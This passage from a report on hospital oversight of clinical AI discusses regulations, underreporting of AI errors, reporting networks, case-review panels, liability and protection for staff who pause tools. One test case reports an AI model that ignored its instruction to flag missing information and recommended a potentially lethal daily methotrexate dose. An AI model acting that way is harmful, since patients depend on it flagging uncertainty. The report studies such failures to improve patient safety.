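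The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Joyce and colleagues note that the guidance counts declining performance and near misses as safety events, even if nobody is hurt. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can keep its accreditation without following it. Medicare's general emergency rules are binding. They require hospitals to plan for events such as equipment failures and cyberattacks and to practise the plan, but not to have a separate plan for each AI tool.

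| Rule | Status | Covers accuracy or monitoring | Requires a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft for drug developers | Draft, not binding | Yes | No |
| FDA and EMA principles | Voluntary | Yes | No |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft | Yes | No |
| EU Annex 11 | In force | Yes | Yes, and tested |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, duties postponed | Yes | No, but people must be able to stop the system |
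| FDA advance approval of device updates | In use | Yes | No |
| Medicare emergency rules | In force | No | Yes, for the hospital as a whole |

### Why failures go unreported

Monitoring AI tools after they go on sale works only if someone reports their failures. ECRI notes that no central system tracks how often health care AI tools give wrong output, or how often that output reaches a patient.

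Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a note, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin. The patient gets a rash and complains, but doesn't know that software wrote the note. A nurse records a prescribing error because the incident form has no box for AI. By the time a manager investigates a month later, the supplier has updated the scribe and nobody has kept the original draft. The hospital reminds its doctors to ask about allergies, but the scribe continues to leave allergies out of notes.

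Joyce and colleagues say that frequent updates, among other things, make such errors harder to track. Fear of blame probably also discourages reporting, since the doctor who signed the faulty note would be reporting her own mistake. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care* lists unreported harm and a culture of blame among its top ten patient safety concerns for 2026.

ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The 35% is the most worrying figure, because finding out is part of these people's job. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures don't show how often the tools fail, because nobody counted how often the respondents' organisations used them.

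Even modest losses at each stage leave few reports. If people notice half of a tool's harmful errors, recognise the tool's part in a fifth of those, and report half of the ones they recognise, the hospital receives one report for every 20 harmful errors. If training then doubles the share that staff recognise, reports will also double, even though the tool is no worse. A hospital that treats every rise in reports as bad news will discourage staff from making the reports it needs.

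### Reporting networks and inventories

In August 2026 ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover suspected AI errors and near misses. The network is free and confidential, and has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Pooling reports could help when hospitals share a supplier, because a fault that looks like an isolated mistake in each hospital may form a pattern across 50 of them. But reporting is voluntary, and staff can report a problem only if they suspect the tool.

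AHRQ recommends adding AI categories to hospitals' existing incident forms. Duke Health, a North Carolina health system, already has an AI flag on its form. When somebody ticks it, a clinician who specialises in AI and the people responsible for the tool join the usual safety review. AHRQ also wants hospitals to tell patients when AI has produced something they will read. A patient is well placed to spot that her visit summary wrongly lists diabetes, and if she knows software wrote it, she can say so in her complaint.

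Joyce and colleagues at Duke would start by having each hospital keep a searchable list of its clinical AI tools, with each tool's purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. Some hospitals also record the version and known risks. With such a list, the radiologist could find out whom to call about the collapsed lungs, and an investigator could find out which version was running that week.

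They also recommend that before a tool goes into use, its team write a plan for pausing it and a substitute workflow for when it is offline. Most AI rules lack such a provision. The plan is useful only if the hospital has staff to carry it out. A separate group, ideally with none of the same members, should review the team's work so that the people who championed a tool aren't the only ones deciding whether it is safe.

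Hospitals seem to have made more progress on approving AI tools than on overseeing them afterwards. At Bryan Health, one of the paper's examples, five groups covering clinical care, security, law, quality and data have each written 12 questions for assessing a proposed tool. Bryan Health is still defining its criteria for overseeing tools in use.

Small hospitals may not have enough specialists or cases to do this alone. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that collects results from certain AI tools at many hospitals and reports back to each. Ten hospitals could each supply 30 of the 300 known cases needed to rule out a miss rate above 1%, if they all run the same version. Joyce and colleagues based their proposals on a workshop and interviews, and offer no data on whether hospitals that follow the proposals catch more failures.

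### Case reviews

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they review deaths and complications to find the causes without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI. A clinician who notices a problem would fill in a short form. Investigators would save the tool's input and output, its version, what the user saw on the screen, and any logs. A mixed panel would then work out what exposed the weakness, how the tool or workflow created the risk, how it affected care, and who will fix the problem and by when.

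One test case concerns a woman with rheumatoid arthritis who asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Her old records omit the frequency, and the label on her pill bottle is for daily use. The AI model recommended renewing the prescription at a daily dose, although its instructions were to point out missing information that could change its advice.

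The panel's remedies include a fixed software rule that checks how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. Neither requires a change to the model, so both would still protect patients if the supplier replaced it.

Investigators will often find that the logs are missing or the version is unknown. Mui and colleagues would continue the review anyway and record the gap as a weakness for the hospital to fix. In the allergy example, the hospital might never prove that the scribe was at fault, but it could start saving drafts.

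The evidence for these reviews is very thin. All five test cases came from prompting commercial models, not from events in hospitals. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match two of the paper's four authors. The classifications are free text rather than choices from a fixed list, so it is unclear what would have counted as disagreement. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the method prospectively.

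They also recommend that the review panel be independent of the people who build the tools or manage supplier relationships. It needs explicit power to assign fixes and follow up on them, and a set threshold for alerting the hospital's leaders, the supplier or a regulator. Otherwise it may describe the same failure every few months without preventing it.

### Who is liable

Suppose the doctor had followed the advice on methotrexate and the patient had been poisoned. The patient's easiest claim would probably be against the doctor, who signed the prescription, because daily methotrexate for arthritis is a well-known error. The hospital chose the tool and could have installed the frequency check. The supplier sold a model that gave dangerous advice. But the model in this test case was instructed to defer to the clinician on every safety-critical decision, and a supplier with similar wording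 in its contract could argue that the doctor was in charge.

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so it is hard to predict how they would divide damages. Mintz reported in November 2026 that several parties were still debating how liability should work. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, which should make it easier to sue suppliers over tools that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

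Responsibility is clearer for drug companies. Thomas Carganico of PQE Group, a consulting firm, told R&D World that responsibility always stays with the life-science company, however many outside tools it uses. In manufacturing, the FDA similarly holds the company's own quality control unit ultimately responsible for the finished drug. This gives companies a strong reason to audit their suppliers. The same rule would be much harsher on a doctor, who can't audit the supplier and usually didn't choose the tool.

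One objection to naming a human overseer at all is that she may take the blame for the automated system's failures. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a hospital gives its radiologists enough time to check each AI-drafted report but not to read each X-ray afresh. If a draft omits a collapsed lung and the radiologist misses it too, she could be blamed because her name is on the report, even though the hospital set the pace.

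The objection is right about blame, but leaving the role unfilled would be worse because nobody would have a clear duty to stop the tool. Hospitals should give one named person on each shift the power to stop it, and hold the managers who set the pace and staffing responsible for errors a checker could not reasonably have caught. The FDA's reviewers need the same protection, since the agency describes its use of AI as "human in the lead", according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

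Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for organisations that share reports of AI failures. US law already keeps some safety reviews confidential, and Mui and colleagues point out that case reviews could qualify. Confidentiality should make staff more candid, but it could also keep evidence from an injured patient. It doesn't cover ordinary medical records, so a hospital can reduce this problem by storing the AI's drafts and version numbers in those records as well as in the review file.

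The person who stops a tool needs protection too. If one in five suspicions is a real fault, four in five stops will look like mistakes. In the X-ray department, each half-day stop would leave about 200 X-rays unread, and everyone would know who had caused the delay. But if she leaves a faulty tool running, the harm may never be discovered. A hospital that wants her to use her authority should state in its policy that it expects false alarms and will not penalize her for them.
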